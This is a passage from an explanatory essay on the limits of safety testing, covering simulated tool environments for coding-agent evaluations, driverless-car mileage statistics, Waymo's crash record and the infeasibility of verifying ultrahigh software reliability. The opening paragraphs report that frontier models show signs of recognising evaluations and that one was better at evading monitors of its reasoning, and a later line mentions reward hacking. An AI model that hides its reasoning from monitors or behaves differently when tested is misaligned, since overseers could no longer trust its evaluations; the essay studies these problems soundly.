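Coding agents are harder to simulate, because they read files and call other programs whose state has since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model invent the tools' responses. They then showed a third model, the judge, one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When they gave the tool simulator more material, including the original conversation and a copy of the code from that time, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost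 the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice differences that this judge missed.

OpenAI used the method on a newer model in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same document, OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation and warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The news site Forkast reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

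Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more such signs and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This evasion makes the signs harder to interpret. If monitors detect test recognition by reading a model's reasoning, a model that reveals less there may recognise more tests than the monitors detect. Mowshowitz argues that, without a change of course, developers should assume that future versions will always recognise when they are being tested.

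### The mileage needed to show that driving is safe

A driverless car company can avoid the problem of artificial tests by counting what happens on public roads. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far its cars would have to go. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate, λ, and deaths occur independently, it drives m miles without one with probability e^(−λm). Setting this to 5% gives

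m = ln(20)/λ = 3.00/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

This is the zero-failure bound with miles in place of tests. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

A fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

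Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing a fleet's injury rate with that of human drivers takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

### What Waymo's record covers

Waymo's driverless cars have now passed, or nearly passed, the first of these distances. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. At Kalra and Paddock's injury rate, human drivers would have injured about 208 people over that distance. If a fleet injured 37, or 82% fewer, the 95%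 interval for the reduction would run from about 75% to 87%.

The comparison still depends on choosing the right human drivers, since city streets at night and suburban roads at noon have different crash rates. It also doesn't extend to deaths, because human drivers would have caused about three in 270 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. Certifying a death rate 82% below the human one would take about 1.5 billion miles without a death.

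In November 2026, several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets. By Waymo's account, these failures caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed the company's headline injury-crash rate even if they had happened during the period it covered.

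The statistic is an average over the roads the cars drove, weighted by how often they drove them. Suppose one mile in 100,000 involves an unusual road closure. A record of 270 million miles then includes about 2,700 such miles, and the cars could handle a large share of them badly without changing the average much. If the company expands to a city where closures are ten times as common, the old average no longer applies.

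Software updates raise a similar difficulty. A fleet might drive 270 million miles under many versions of its software, with only the last 10 million under the current one. If no one died in those 10 million miles, the company could certify only that the death rate is at most 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. The earlier miles count only if there is reason to believe that the update introduced no new danger. That is often plausible, because updates usually fix known faults, but the mileage doesn't prove it. Language models change more abruptly. Calculator hacking, for example, appeared with GPT-5.1.

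Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day, so about three cars fail daily. In a second fleet of the same size, an event such as a faulty map update has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of making all 3,000 cars fail together. The second fleet also averages three failures a day, but it has a 91% chance of going 90 days without any. Those 90 days amount to only 90 independent trials. An analyst who treated them as 270,000 independent car-days would certify a failure rate of at most one in 90,000 per car-day, when the true rate is one in a thousand.

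### Reliability beyond the reach of testing

Aviation engineers aim for much lower failure rates, commonly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for the most critical aircraft systems. Showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 34 years for 10,000 copies running continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded from calculations like this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish such rates.

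They also examined a way round the problem, which is to have separate teams write several versions of a program so that the system fails only if the versions fail together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. But teams tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. If just 1% of each version's failures coincide with the other's, the joint rate is one in ten million hours, a thousand times higher. Ruling out this much overlap by testing requires measuring the joint failure rate directly, which takes as long as testing a single system to the same standard.

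Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much earlier evidence could shorten the test. They used Bayesian reasoning, in which an engineer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it in the light of the results. In a simple case, the engineer's starting belief is worth b hours of failure-free operation. After t real hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

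(b + t)/(b + t + s).

For an engineer with no useful prior evidence, b = 0. After a thousand failure-free hours, the system then has a 50% chance of surviving another thousand hours and about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. For the chance of surviving another million hours to reach 50% after the same test, b must be 999,000, which means nearly all the confidence comes from what the engineer believed before the test.

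Testing is still good at exposing systems that are much worse than expected. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a system fails once in a billion hours, but allows a 10% chance that a serious fault makes it fail once in 10,000 hours. After 50,000 hours without a failure, the probability of the serious fault drops from 10% to less than 0.1%. If the fault would instead cause one failure in ten million hours, the same 50,000 hours without a failure lower its probability only from 10% to 9.96%. The average failure rate, weighted by the probability of each case, is then still about 11 times the target of one failure in a billion hours.

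To meet the target, the engineer would need some other reason to dismiss the milder fault. Littlewood and Strigini considered several, including careful development, experience with similar products and mathematical proofs about the program. They found none strong enough, alone or combined with feasible testing, to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Experience with similar products helps only as far as the new product resembles the old ones, and a proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is right.
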